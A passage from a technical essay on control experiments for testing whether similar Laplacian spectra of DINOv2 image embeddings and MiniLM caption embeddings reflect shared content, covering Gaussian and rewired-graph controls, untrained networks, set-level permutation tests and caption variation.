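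A Gaussian control uses as many random points as there are embeddings, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and its graph is built in the same way. If the model scales its embeddings to unit length, the random points need the same scaling. If the control has nearly the same spectrum as the model, the spectrum reflects little more than how far the embeddings spread in each direction, and covariance eigenvalues would have been enough.

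Rewiring changes the graph instead, by replacing two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b, and repeating such swaps many times. Every item keeps its number of neighbours (its degree), so hubs remain hubs, but any groups dissolve. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) shows why keeping degrees fixed matters. Neural networks with the wiring of a real brain seemed to do better than randomly wired ones, but the advantage disappeared when the random graphs had the same degrees.

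Network researchers already combine such controls with Laplacian eigenvalues. *Network-ensemble comparisons with stochastic rewiring and von Neumann entropy* (Li, 2017) compares a network with rewired versions of itself, using an entropy calculated from the Laplacian spectrum. *Kernel classification of connectomes based on earth mover's distance between graph spectra* (2016) compares the normalised Laplacian spectra of brain networks with those of three random models. The closest match was a small-world model, in which most links are local and a few are random.

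Both controls are easy to pass, since any two strongly clustered clouds are likely to be closer to each other than to copies without clusters. A harder control would rewire edges while preserving the number of edges within each group and between each pair of groups. If the rewired copies matched the original spectra, group sizes and edge counts would explain the similarity.

#### Untrained networks

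An untrained network shows how much of the shape comes from the inputs and the architecture. Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks and found that CKA rose with the number of dimensions but was zero after calibration. Their inputs were random noise, whereas photographs and captions already have structure that a random network can preserve. For example, an untrained text model may still place captions close together if they share many words.

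If DINOv2 and MiniLM were no closer to each other than to their untrained versions, it would be hard to attribute their similarity to what they had learned. Finding them closer to each other would show that training had changed both point clouds in a similar way, but the change could be as simple as points forming tighter groups.

#### Unrelated items

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a set of embeddings depends on the evaluation data as well as on the model. Running MiniLM on unrelated sentences would give one distance to compare with 0.043, but a proper test needs many distances.

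A permutation test becomes possible again if it shuffles whole sets instead of single items. For example:

1. Collect 20 sets of 1,000 captioned photographs, each on a different theme.
2. Compute DINOv2's spectrum for the photographs in each set and MiniLM's spectrum for the captions.
3. Average the 20 distances between spectra from the same set.
4. Reassign the caption sets to the photograph sets at random, average again, and repeat 500 times.

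The shuffling test works because different sets have different spectra. If the true average were lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, changes in content would affect the shapes of both models' clouds in similar ways. Otherwise, the distance of 0.043 would be little evidence of shared content. Repeating the test with untrained networks would show whether the effect required learning.

#### Repeated samples

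The last control measures how much the distance varies for reasons unrelated to the models. It uses separate samples because drawing items with replacement, as in an ordinary bootstrap, would put duplicates in the graph, and each item and its copy would be nearest neighbours at distance 0.

*Back into Plato's Cave* found that neighbour overlap falls as the number of items grows if k, the number of neighbours, stays fixed. Herbst and colleagues note that overlap remains stable if k grows in proportion to the number of items. The Laplacian distance may behave differently, so it is worth testing larger samples both with k fixed at 15 and with k set to 1.5 percent of the items.

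Captions are another source of variation. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used CKA to compare a large DINOv2 model with 16 language models. With single captions, a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters was more aligned with DINOv2 than any of the 7-billion-parameter models. After Kutlu corrected for differences between captions of the same scene, the encoder fell behind the Pythia family on a set of video clips. Part of its lead came from embedding different descriptions of one scene more consistently.

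Sarkar reduces this noise by averaging five captions per photograph, but averaging may also change the shape of the text cloud. Repeating the comparison with one, two and five captions would show how much it does. Comparing MiniLM with itself on two sets of captions would show how close two spectra are when only the captions differ.
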